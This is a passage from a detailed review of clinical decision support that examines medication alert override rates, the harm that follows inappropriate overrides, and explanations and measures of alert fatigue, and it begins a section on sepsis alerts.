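| 10 of 100 | Overrides everything | 100 | 90% |
| 60 of 100 | Judges every alert correctly | 40 | 100% |
| 60 of 100 | Overrides everything | 100 | 40% |

If a clinician overrides every alert without reading it, 90% of the overrides will be judged appropriate with the poor alerts and 40% with the good ones. So a high share of appropriate overrides may mean only that most of the alerts were worthless, and a low share can occur in a system with well-chosen alerts.

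Kidney alerts in the Boston practices probably had a low score partly because the software adjusted the default dose to the patient's kidney function and the hospitals had switched off its alerts for mild impairment, so more of the remaining alerts deserved attention. Slight and colleagues also studied a system whose owners had already removed many unimportant interaction alerts.

Poly and colleagues list a study of intensive care at Brigham and Women's from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital used a home-built system, in which reviewers judged 27% of overrides of kidney-related alerts appropriate. In a study from 2016 and 2017, after the hospital switched to a commercial system, the figure was 87.5%. The new system's kidney-related alerts were much less useful, so doctors were more often right to override them. A change in doctors' judgment is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

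Alert quality cannot explain all of the variation in how many overrides are judged appropriate, because reviewers have disagreed about alerts from the same clinics and years. For outpatient kidney alerts between 2009 and 2011, Cho and colleagues judged 29.4% of overrides appropriate, while Nanji and colleagues judged 12% appropriate in their 2014 study. The gap was larger for interaction alerts, at 68.2% in Slight and colleagues' study and 12% in Nanji's (if the review copied that number correctly). The studies differed in both their samples and their criteria.

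A study from a German hospital shows that the share of alerts that pass review depends heavily on what reviewers ask. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital examine 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software classed as severe. The pharmacists judged the content correct in 535 cases (82.7%), but they judged only 105 alerts (16% of the total) relevant to the patient. For example, the blood pressure drug candesartan and the diuretic spironolactone can together raise potassium to dangerous levels. A warning about the pair is correct, but the pharmacists did not count it as relevant if the patient's potassium was normal. One could object that a normal result today does not rule out a high one next week. Reviewers who took that risk into account would have counted more alerts as relevant,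 and more overrides of such alerts would look like mistakes.

Whether an alert is relevant also depends on the patients. The hospital's four departments all used the same software, but the share of alerts with correct content that were relevant ranged from 9.1% to 40.9% across departments.

### Bad doctors or bad alerts?

A rate of 95% could mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor, and the rate alone cannot settle which. It is not even a reliable guide to the number of mistakes. Applying the reviewers' verdicts to all alerts, the Boston kidney alerts produced about 55 inappropriate overrides for every 100 alerts, and the Riyadh alerts about 20, although the override rate was far higher in Riyadh. (The comparison is rough, since the Boston sample came only from prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts.)

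*Provider variation in responses to warnings* found that differences between prescribers accounted for 11% of the overall variability in override rates. Most of the variability therefore came from other factors, such as the alert and the patient, which suggests that careless doctors are not the main cause of overrides. Individual habits still matter, and override rates varied widely between prescribers. *The effect of provider characteristics on the responses to medication-related decision support* found that doctors in training, physicians who saw fewer patients, and graduates of the five top-ranked American medical schools were more likely to ignore alerts.

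In the kidney study, the doctors who overrode the most alerts were not clearly wrong more often than the others. The 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% in the comparison group. Reviewers considered 28.4% of the heavy overriders' decisions appropriate, compared with 31.6% of the others'. The samples were small enough to miss a real gap of ten percentage points, but there is no sign that a few reckless prescribers caused the high rate of inappropriate overrides.

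Whether clinicians override an alert can depend heavily on the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers. They overrode 60% when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before, and 4% when there was none. Rheumatologists overrode 57% and emergency doctors 4%, perhaps largely because more of the rheumatologists' patients had taken the painkillers before. The study did not establish that the overrides were safe.

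Prescribers in Birmingham overrode allergy alerts at nearly the same rate whatever the apparent risk, which fits habit better than careful judgment. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of this. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Masud and colleagues suggest that between half and 70% of the alerts could safely be removed because the patients had apparently tolerated the drug, but they also raise the possibility that prescribers override most alerts by habit. Such a habit is easier to acquire when nine out of ten alerts concern a drug other than the one on the allergy list.

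Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of 62 prescribers and judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. Of the 62 prescribers, 37 had made at least three inappropriate overrides. These prescribers were the heaviest overriders in their practices, yet about two-thirds of their overrides were appropriate by the panel's criteria.

The best test is to compare how doctors treat relevant and irrelevant alerts, but few studies review the accepted alerts as well as the overridden ones, which this requires. In the Seoul study, physicians overrode about 96% of the irrelevant alerts and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%), so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. With only 28 relevant alerts, the true share that they wrongly dismissed could be anywhere from about a third to almost three-quarters. Of the 355 overrides in the sample, 340 were justified because the alerts were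 irrelevant.

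## Patient harm after overridden medication alerts

Most overrides lead to no detectable harm. Injuries are more common after overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate. However, most of the evidence comes from one Boston hospital, Brigham and Women's, and does not establish how many injuries clinicians would have prevented by heeding the alerts.

### The study of six intensive care units

In the main study, Adrian Wong and others followed patients in six of the hospital's adult intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Drug injuries are more common there than on ordinary wards because intensive care patients receive many high-risk drugs, which their failing organs process unpredictably.

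The software showed 24,231 alerts of five types, and clinicians overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers focused on common or potentially serious kinds of alert, which left 2,448 overrides in 712 hospital stays. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of these appropriate. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and the team searched those patients' charts for injuries linked to the alert. The reviewers who decided whether the drug had caused an injury did not know how the pharmacists had judged the override.

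Poly and colleagues reported 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of an event (overrides followed by an event divided by overrides not followed by one) were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care.

Suppose patients receive the drug after 1,000 overrides, 800 appropriate and 200 inappropriate. At the published rates, about 22 events would follow the appropriate overrides and 33 would follow the inappropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, a fifth of the total, would therefore account for 60% of the events, but no event would follow 167 of those 200 overrides.

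These rates are too high for the study as a whole. They imply 55 events per 1,000 overrides, but the researchers found 56 events after 1,636 overrides, or about 34 per 1,000. The figures differ because 16.5 and 2.74 are plain averages of the rates for the five types of alert, so the 41 dose overrides count as much as the 1,806 interaction overrides.

| Type of alert | Overrides studied | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
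|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 1,806 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Kidney function | 303 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Allergy | 277 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Dose | 41 | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Age | 21 | 11.1 | 0 |

Interaction alerts made up about three-quarters of the sample, so their rates are a better guide. At those rates, 16 events would follow the 800 appropriate overrides and 23 would follow the 200 inappropriate ones. The total of 39 is lower, but about 60% of the events would still follow inappropriate overrides.

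The other rows rest on very few cases. The two dose rates correspond to 3 events after 17 overrides and 1 after 9, too few to show a difference. The high rate of 30.8 for kidney alerts means 4 events after 13 overrides, or at most 8 after 26, and it describes a small minority of kidney alerts. Shah, Amato and Garlo (2021), in *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides*, found that clinicians overrode every kidney alert studied over a year and that nearly all of the alerts were inappropriate. A hospital could not prevent many injuries just by making all its kidney alerts harder to dismiss.

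### What the researchers counted as harm

Of the 56 events, the reviewers classed only 4 as definite, meaning that nothing except the drug could have caused the injury. They called the other 52 "potential", which here means an injury that might have had another cause, not an error that did no harm. For example, confusion in an intensive care patient can come from a sedative or from the illness itself.

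The definition of an injury was also broad, and included any corrected QT interval above 500 milliseconds. This interval, measured on a heart tracing, shows how long the heart takes to reset between beats. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm, but the patient may feel nothing and recover without treatment. Readings above 500 milliseconds accounted for 36 of the 56 events. Three of the four definite events followed alerts that the drug matched a recorded allergy, such as a flushing reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin.

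The cause of the one life-threatening event was hard to determine. The patient arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds, already above the threshold. A clinician overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to ritonavir, an HIV drug the patient took at home. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart went into a fatal type of rhythm and stopped, and death followed a few days later. The reviewers considered the override a possible cause.

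The researchers would have missed some injuries because they stopped looking when the drug order ended or the patient left hospital. Many of the alerts about contraindicated pairs concerned simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle when another drug slows its breakdown. That damage usually takes longer to appear than a stay in intensive care lasts.

### Whether heeding the alert would have helped

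The sixfold difference does not mean that inappropriate overrides cause six times as much harm, because sicker patients have more drug orders, overrides and complications, whatever the doctor does with the alert. Adjusting for age, sex and an organ failure score barely changed the odds ratio, which was 6.13 before adjustment. But the researchers recorded that score at the patient's first override in the study, so it could miss a later decline.

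A more serious problem is that the criteria for judging an override included the patient's QT interval before treatment. Overrides for patients who started with a long interval were therefore more likely to be judged inappropriate, and those patients were also more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds later. Some of the association therefore results from how inappropriate overrides were defined. The association is still good evidence that the criteria identify patients in danger, as an alert is supposed to do.

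The longer stays are weaker evidence. An inappropriate override could cause an injury that keeps a patient in intensive care, but a longer stay also gives clinicians more time to make an inappropriate override. The researchers added this analysis after they designed the study. Each hospital stay contributed more than three overrides on average, and the published methods mention no correction for repeated overrides in the same patient. One patient with a persistently long QT interval could have contributed several events.

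Even if the wrong overrides caused the whole difference in event rates, heeding the alerts would not eliminate the harm, because most patients would still need some treatment, which carries its own risks. In the 1,000-override example, suppose the doctors had heeded all 200 alerts that they wrongly overrode, and the replacement treatments had caused events at the lower rate of 2.74 per 100. Five or six events would have followed instead of 33, so about half of all 55 events would have been prevented. The true benefit would be smaller if the illness, rather than the drug, caused some of the events.

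The association between inappropriate overrides and harm was weaker in a 2020 study of high-priority interaction alerts at an academic health centre. When patients received the drugs, adverse events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Reviewers considered only 1 of 193 overrides of the most severe alerts appropriate, so a higher rate of inappropriate overrides does not necessarily come with a sixfold difference in harm.

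### The two smaller Boston studies

In an earlier study, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), Wong, Amato and colleagues started with more than 47,000 overrides from Brigham and Women's intensive care units between 2009 and 2011, but looked for injuries in only a sample. Patients received the drug after 366 of the sampled overrides, and 7 adverse drug events followed, or about 2 per 100 such overrides. They reported that these events were more likely when the override was inappropriate. In one case described by Poly and colleagues, a prescriber overrode an alert about a previous reaction to vancomycin on the grounds that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the patient developed a patchy rash.

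The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were only seven events. Poly and colleagues say that five studies linked inappropriate overrides to more harm, but one of the five appears to be the 2002 study of allergy alerts at Brigham and Women's. Reviewers in that study judged every override they examined to be justified, so there were no inappropriate overrides to compare.

The third study, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), examined 1,418 overrides of alerts for doses at least 5% above the daily maximum. It isn't fully independent of the main study, because it covered the same kinds of intensive care unit at the same hospital during much of the same period.

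| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,259 | 159 |
| Patient received the drug | 791 (63%) | 20 (13%) |
| Adverse drug events | 10 | 1 |
| Events per 100 overrides after which the drug was given | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The difference between the rates of 5.0 and 1.3 could easily have arisen by chance. Fisher's exact test, the method named in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for these counts, so the published value of less than 0.001 cannot be right. The higher rate depends on a single patient with a kidney injury, who became confused while taking too much of the antibiotic cefepime. The reviewers thought the drug was a possible cause.

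Of the 159 inappropriate orders, 139 never reached the patient. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught the errors. Fifteen of the overridden orders looked like data-entry errors, such as an extra zero or a total dose entered as a dose per kilogram. The same kind of mistake led to the Septra overdose at UCSF, where the later checks failed. Later checks seem to have worked most of the time in Boston, so the harm that follows an override depends partly on whether the people who see the order next catch the error.

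The researchers describe all ten events after appropriate overrides as non-preventable, but some of the details suggest otherwise. One patient was taking 2 mg of the sedative alprazolam every eight hours, the same dose as at home, and became so lethargic that a nurse asked for it to be halved. Another became sleepy on 40 mg of citalopram, and the doctors cut the dose to 20 mg. Continuing a patient's usual dose is reasonable, but lowering it in response to the alert might have avoided the problem, so an alert may be useful even when overriding it is judged appropriate.

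### Estimates of the national cost

*The national cost of adverse drug events* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2018) extrapolated from 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's to all 29.7 million adult hospital discharges in the United States in 2014. It estimated that clinicians inappropriately overrode 5.5 million of 78.8 million medication alerts, and that about 196,600 adverse drug events followed those overrides. It put the cost of treating the preventable events at between $871 million and $1.8 billion.

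The estimate is equivalent to 3.6 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, far below the intensive care study's 16.5. A lower rate is reasonable because most inpatients are not in intensive care. But the total depends on one hospital's alerts and prescribing habits being typical of the country, and on the overrides having caused the events. The researchers left out lawsuits and the cost of the injuries to patients, which would raise the cost estimate.

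Slight and colleagues also calculated that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours responding to the alerts, or eight seconds per alert, at a cost of $16.9 million. On these figures, that time cost at most 2% as much as the injuries, although the calculation leaves out the effect of unnecessary alerts on attention.

### What controlled trials add

Trials that compare patients treated with and without decision support avoid the problem of sicker patients attracting more overrides. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from a typical 39% to about 45%. The gain for prescribing was 4.4 points.

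The effect on patients' health was much smaller. In the 30 trials that reported yes-or-no clinical results, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and in at least a quarter of the trials the results were slightly worse with decision support. Many of these results were targets such as blood pressure, and the trials included reminders about vaccines and tests as well as drug warnings. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how many injuries a drug interaction alert prevents.

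*How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (Lampe, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) focuses on medication safety in primary and long-term care. Nine of the 15 studies whose main outcome was a process measure, such as prescribing errors, found a significant improvement, compared with only one of the five whose main outcome was harm.

Alerts may prevent injuries even when trials find no significant effect, because serious injuries are rare and trials need to be very large to detect a change. The intensive care study found 4 definite events after 1,636 overrides. A trial with a standard 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate would need roughly 19,000 such overrides in each group, and more if it assigned whole wards rather than individual patients.

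Low use also makes decision support look less effective in trials. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians used decision support in only 34.2% of the cases where they could have. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported this figure. If clinicians use the software for only a third of patients, a trial will show about a third of the benefit of using it for everyone. A trial may therefore show little benefit because the advice was bad or because few clinicians read it.

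In a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when software warned only about interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. The trial's main outcome was exposure to those combinations rather than injury, but Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care.

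## How repeated alerts weaken attention

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but researchers use the term for several different processes. Each should produce a different pattern of responses, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four explanations

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two explanations for alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, clinicians have too much information and too little time to sort relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. In desensitization, they respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. Research on alarms suggests distrust as another explanation, in which people learn how often an alarm is false and adjust their responses. Clinicians may also close alerts out of habit, as the click becomes automatic.

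| Explanation | When responses should fall | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive overload | When clinicians have more work, harder cases or more alerts to sort through | Less work or fewer alerts |
| Desensitization | As clinicians see the same alert again, even if it is usually right | Retiring old alerts or changing how they look |
| Distrust | As the share of false alerts rises | More accurate alerts |
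| Habit | After a run of dismissals, with each click coming faster | Changing the look of the alert or the steps needed to close it |

These processes are hard to separate in practice. When a useless warning appears at every visit, it adds to the clutter and becomes familiar, while the doctor learns that it is usually wrong and gets practice closing it.

### Why a rational reader dismisses more alerts

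Distrust of alerts can be reasonable. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signals from noise, shows that even a clinician who weighs every alert sensibly should dismiss more true alerts as the share of false ones grows.

Suppose a clinician glances at an alert and the patient's record and forms an impression of how worrying the warning is. Call the strength of that impression x. Among false alerts, x follows a bell curve centred on 0. Among true alerts, it follows a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"), measured in standard deviations. The curves overlap, so some false alerts look worse than some true ones. The larger d′ is, the more reliably the clinician can tell true alerts from false ones. For a sense of scale, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment with two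 automated alarms for faulty products. When half the products were faulty, the alarm with a d′ of 2.6 was right 90% of the time and the one with a d′ of 1.05 was right 70% of the time.

The clinician acts on an alert if x exceeds some cutoff. Let p be the share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value), M the cost of dismissing a true alert, and F the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of dismissing is greater:

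p × f₁(x) × M > (1 − p) × f₀(x) × F

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the heights of the curves for true and false alerts. For these bell curves, f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x) equals exp(d′x − d′²/2). Solving for x gives the optimal cutoff, or criterion:

x* = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]

As p falls, (1 − p)/p grows and the cutoff rises, so the clinician needs a stronger impression before acting. The table shows the result for a hypothetical clinician with a d′ of 1.5, for whom dismissing a true alert is ten times as bad as acting on a false one.

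| Share of alerts that are true | Optimal cutoff | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | All alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.79 | 99% | 78% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 79% | 25% | 70% |
| 2% | 1.81 | 38% | 4% | 96% |

The clinician is equally good at telling true alerts from false ones in every row. When only 2% of the alerts are true, a clinician following the best policy still dismisses 96% of all alerts, including most of the true ones.

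It also leaves clinicians little reason to read the alerts. In the last row, 1,000 alerts include 20 true ones, and the clinician dismisses about 12 of those 20. Compared with dismissing all 1,000 unread, reading them saves only as much as avoiding about 41 needless responses. If a needless response takes a minute, reading is worthwhile only if it takes less than about two and a half seconds per alert.

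A clinician whose distrust of alerts is sensible should also override fewer of them when more is at risk. If dismissing a true alert did a hundred times as much harm as acting on a false one, the same clinician should act on 89% of the true alerts, even when only 2% of alerts are true. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, which covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, provides some evidence of this pattern. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill.

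Doctors in the Seoul emergency department study overrode just over half of the relevant alerts and nearly all of the irrelevant ones, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1.7. Their cutoff would have been optimal if wrongly dismissing an alert were only about three times as harmful as wrongly heeding one. That ratio seems low for a medication error, but the alerts were passive, so some of the doctors may never have read them.

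Distrust raises the cutoff but leaves d′ unchanged. Overload and habit can lower d′, because a clinician who doesn't read an alert learns nothing from it. Researchers can't distinguish these effects from the override rate alone, since it can rise in either case. They would also need to know which alerts were true.

### Workload and repeated reminders

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitization using records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug interaction and allergy alerts.

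The share of alerts that clinicians accepted did not detectably vary with how many patients or visits they had. This fits the earlier finding that physicians who saw fewer patients were more likely to ignore medication alerts.

The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The researchers counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year, and about a quarter of reminders were repeats.

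These figures compare clinicians' averages, so they don't show that any one clinician became less responsive. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a clinician who dismisses a reminder without doing what it recommends is likely to see it again. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which overload doesn't easily explain. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the patients' complicated drug regimens may explain this result.

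The drug alerts provided little evidence about fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of later repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first alert. Either habit or consistent clinical judgment could explain this pattern. Nurse practitioners accepted only 0.9% of drug alerts, but they did so more than four times as often as physicians in the same clinics, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were.

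To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. If novelty were wearing off, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one may not have seemed new for long.

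An earlier study, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012), did find a decline in doctors' responses to alerts that asked them to consider patients for a research study. Over 36 weeks, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35%. Referrals fell further, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study*. Doctors may have tired of the alerts, but they may also have already approached many of the suitable patients.

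The best experimental evidence for overload that Ancker and colleagues cite comes from outside electronic records. Baseman and others randomly assigned health workers to receive public health messages by email, fax or text. Recipients' odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

### Alerts seen in the past three months

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, distinguished the other alerts in a visit from those the doctor had seen over the previous 90 days. They studied a passive alert at UCLA Health that appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. They counted it as a response if the doctor added a diagnosis, opened a link to guidance or recorded what was being done. The data covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians.

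The researchers divided the visits into four nearly equal groups by the number of reminders the physician had recently seen. They excluded medication alerts from the count and adjusted for differences among physicians and among patients.

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted response rate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

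Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. The response rate was 35.2% when the depression alert was the only one and 29.7% when there were at least three others. Only the middle two exposure groups showed this difference. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians who had recently seen few alerts could cope with several at once, while those who had seen the most were already responding so little that extra alerts made no difference.

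For almost two years, physicians responded to between 50% and 60% of the depression alerts. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in visits with a depression alert doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses then declined gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade that November and before California's COVID-19 shutdown.

This looks more like a response to accumulated exposure than to momentary overload. The results were similar when the researchers compared each physician with themselves at other times, so permanent differences between physicians are unlikely to explain them. But the model did not adjust for the date, and the depression alert was getting older as other alerts multiplied, so some of the apparent effect of exposure could be desensitization to the depression alert itself. Physicians with more visits also see more alerts in 90 days, so the alert count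 partly measures workload.

Physicians still paid some attention to the alert. The odds of a response rose by about 5% for each additional point on the questionnaire's depression score, which appeared at the top of the alert. Physicians could also ignore the alert without neglecting the patient, because it appeared even when depression was already on the patient's problem list. They were less likely to respond in those cases.

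### Seconds on the screen

Dwell time is the interval between an alert's appearance and the click that closes it. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) measured dwell time for 1.2 million interruptive alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. The study excluded drug interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, which the researchers could not time accurately.

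A typical clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. Even the 5% of clinicians who saw the most alerts averaged only about 13 minutes a month. Elias and colleagues conclude that lost time is unlikely to cause alert fatigue and that the interruptions may matter more.

Clinicians also close alerts faster with practice. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, the median time clinicians spent on it fell from 10 seconds at first to 6 seconds by the third month, and stayed there. The alert required them to choose or type an explanation, which limits how fast anyone can close it. Patient safety alerts stayed open about twice as long as other alerts (5.2 seconds versus 2.6), but more of them may have required extra steps, so the difference does not prove that clinicians read them more carefully.

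In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) used similar logs to study habit at a hospital campus in Singapore. They followed a custom-built alert about urinary catheters from its launch, so no doctor had seen it before. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient with a long-term catheter, and it kept returning until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91.2%.

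Average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the 60th. Doctors dismissed 13% of all alerts in under a second, too quickly to have read the text. The pattern was similar from interns to senior specialists.

The researchers calculated each doctor's habit strength, H, with a formula from models of learning:

H(next) = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the speed of learning. With α at 0.05, a doctor's H rises from 0 to 0.64 after 20 dismissals in a row, and acting on one alert lowers it only to 0.61. A rise of one standard deviation in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

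But H is a weighted average of the doctor's past choices, so it would also rise for a doctor who had good reasons to dismiss every alert. Each patient triggered an average of about 35 alerts, and many of the doctors who opened the record may not have been responsible for the catheter. Wang and colleagues adjusted for stable differences between doctors and for how often each had seen the alert for the same patient, but they did not check whether the dismissals were justified.

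Familiarity could also explain the shrinking response time without any loss of attention. The catheter alert always contained the same question, so a doctor could recognise it without reading it. Relying on recognition is riskier with drug interaction alerts, because an alert that looks the same may involve a more dangerous pair of drugs.

### What prescribers do in simulations and say in interviews

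In a simulation, researchers know in advance which alerts are correct. Van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, asked 18 hospital physicians to enter 35 orders for fictional patients, which set off 13 different alerts. The physicians did not know what the researchers were observing, and were interviewed afterwards about their choices. According to Ancker and colleagues, 13% of the alerts led to errors in which a physician acted without conscious attention. They give the count as 8 of 211, which is 4%, so one of the numbers must be wrong, and the 8 may be a misprint for 28. Based on the simulation, van der Sijs and colleagues also questioned whether showing two alerts on one screen is safe.

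A review of real patients' charts by Miller and others, cited by Ancker and colleagues, also points to clutter. It examined interactions with warfarin, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts displayed at the same time.

Logs and simulations capture little of what clinicians experience. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors said they missed some alerts and closed others after recognising a title, colour or layout. One compared the process to "whack-a-mole". Another knew what an alert was about but said they would have forgotten by the next day which drugs it named.

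The doctors often didn't find these shortcuts tiring. They found it more exhausting to work out what an ambiguous alert meant and what to do about it. This effort eventually led some of them to click past such alerts quickly, so overload may come first and habit may develop as a way to cope.

Several accounts support distrust as an explanation for weakened attention. The doctors rarely complained about the number of alerts alone, but did complain about irrelevant or repetitive alerts and about several arriving at once. Some had become suspicious of alerts in general. Others said they had broken the habit of dismissing alerts after making a mistake or changing roles, but later returned to it. Doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues do it, so a new doctor can pick up the habit before seeing many alerts.

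The interviewees were volunteers, and people are poor at reporting what they do automatically. Still, their accounts show why speed is an ambiguous measure of attention. A doctor may close an alert quickly after recognising it correctly, and may even find the reminder useful. A doctor who keeps an alert open for longer may be thinking carefully or may find the message confusing.

### How to measure fatigue

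Despite the large literature on alert fatigue, few researchers have specified how to measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at clinicians. Only one review defined fatigue in measurable terms, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

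Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses. Researchers would first establish a baseline, then judge responses against explicit criteria and adjust for other influences, such as seasonal changes in workload. Requiring a sustained fall would help rule out a temporary drop, such as one bad week. Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it.

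The share of alerts that receive an appropriate response has an advantage over the override rate as a measure of fatigue, because a clinician who correctly overrides more alerts would not count as fatigued. But it could miss severe fatigue if the mix of alerts changes. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts a month, of which 40 are valid and call for a change, and responds correctly to 85. The hospital then adds 300 useless alerts, and the doctor starts overriding everything. Now 360 of 400 responses are appropriate, so the rate has risen from 85% to 90% even though the doctor is overriding all 40 valid alerts. Measuring responses to valid alerts separately would avoid this problem.

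Ray and colleagues also argue that similar override rates for different types of alert would be stronger evidence of fatigue than differing rates. A fatigued clinician would override every alert, relevant or not, so the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. They cite the 2014 outpatient study by Nanji and others, in which drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but other types had higher override rates overall. Ray and colleagues think that prescribers may have misjudged how serious the interactions were, or that the alerts were badly designed. If so, stating the danger more clearly might work better than showing fewer alerts, which could remove some that patients need.

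The argument fits signal detection theory, in which clinicians who still weigh each alert should treat accurate and inaccurate types differently. On this view, the near-identical override rates for severe and mild allergy alerts in Birmingham, Alabama, would be a sign of fatigue. However, rates could also be similar because all the alerts are equally poor. Differing rates do not rule out fatigue either, since the Australian doctors described tiring of particular types of alert.

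Finding a baseline may be the hardest part, because most clinicians have been dismissing alerts for years. A new alert would provide one, but researchers would have to follow it for long enough to see whether responses decline. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) found in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* that 33 of 70 sets of observations came from the first six months after a hospital introduced the software. At UCLA, responses to the depression alert held steady for almost two years before they began to fall.

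## Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Sepsis and deterioration alerts fire when a patient's condition changes, rather than when a clinician enters an order, so overriding one means not responding to it. The reasons for these non-responses are even harder to determine from the logs than the reasons for medication overrides, because a doctor who ignored the alert and one who examined the patient and found nothing wrong can leave the same record.

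### From measurements to an alert

The software first turns measurements into a risk score. One example is the Epic Deterioration Index, part of the widely used record system from the American company Epic Systems. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, it uses 31 measures to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, through logistic regression (a formula that weights each measurement and converts the total into a risk). Other scores are much simpler, such as the quick SOFA score (qSOFA), which counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

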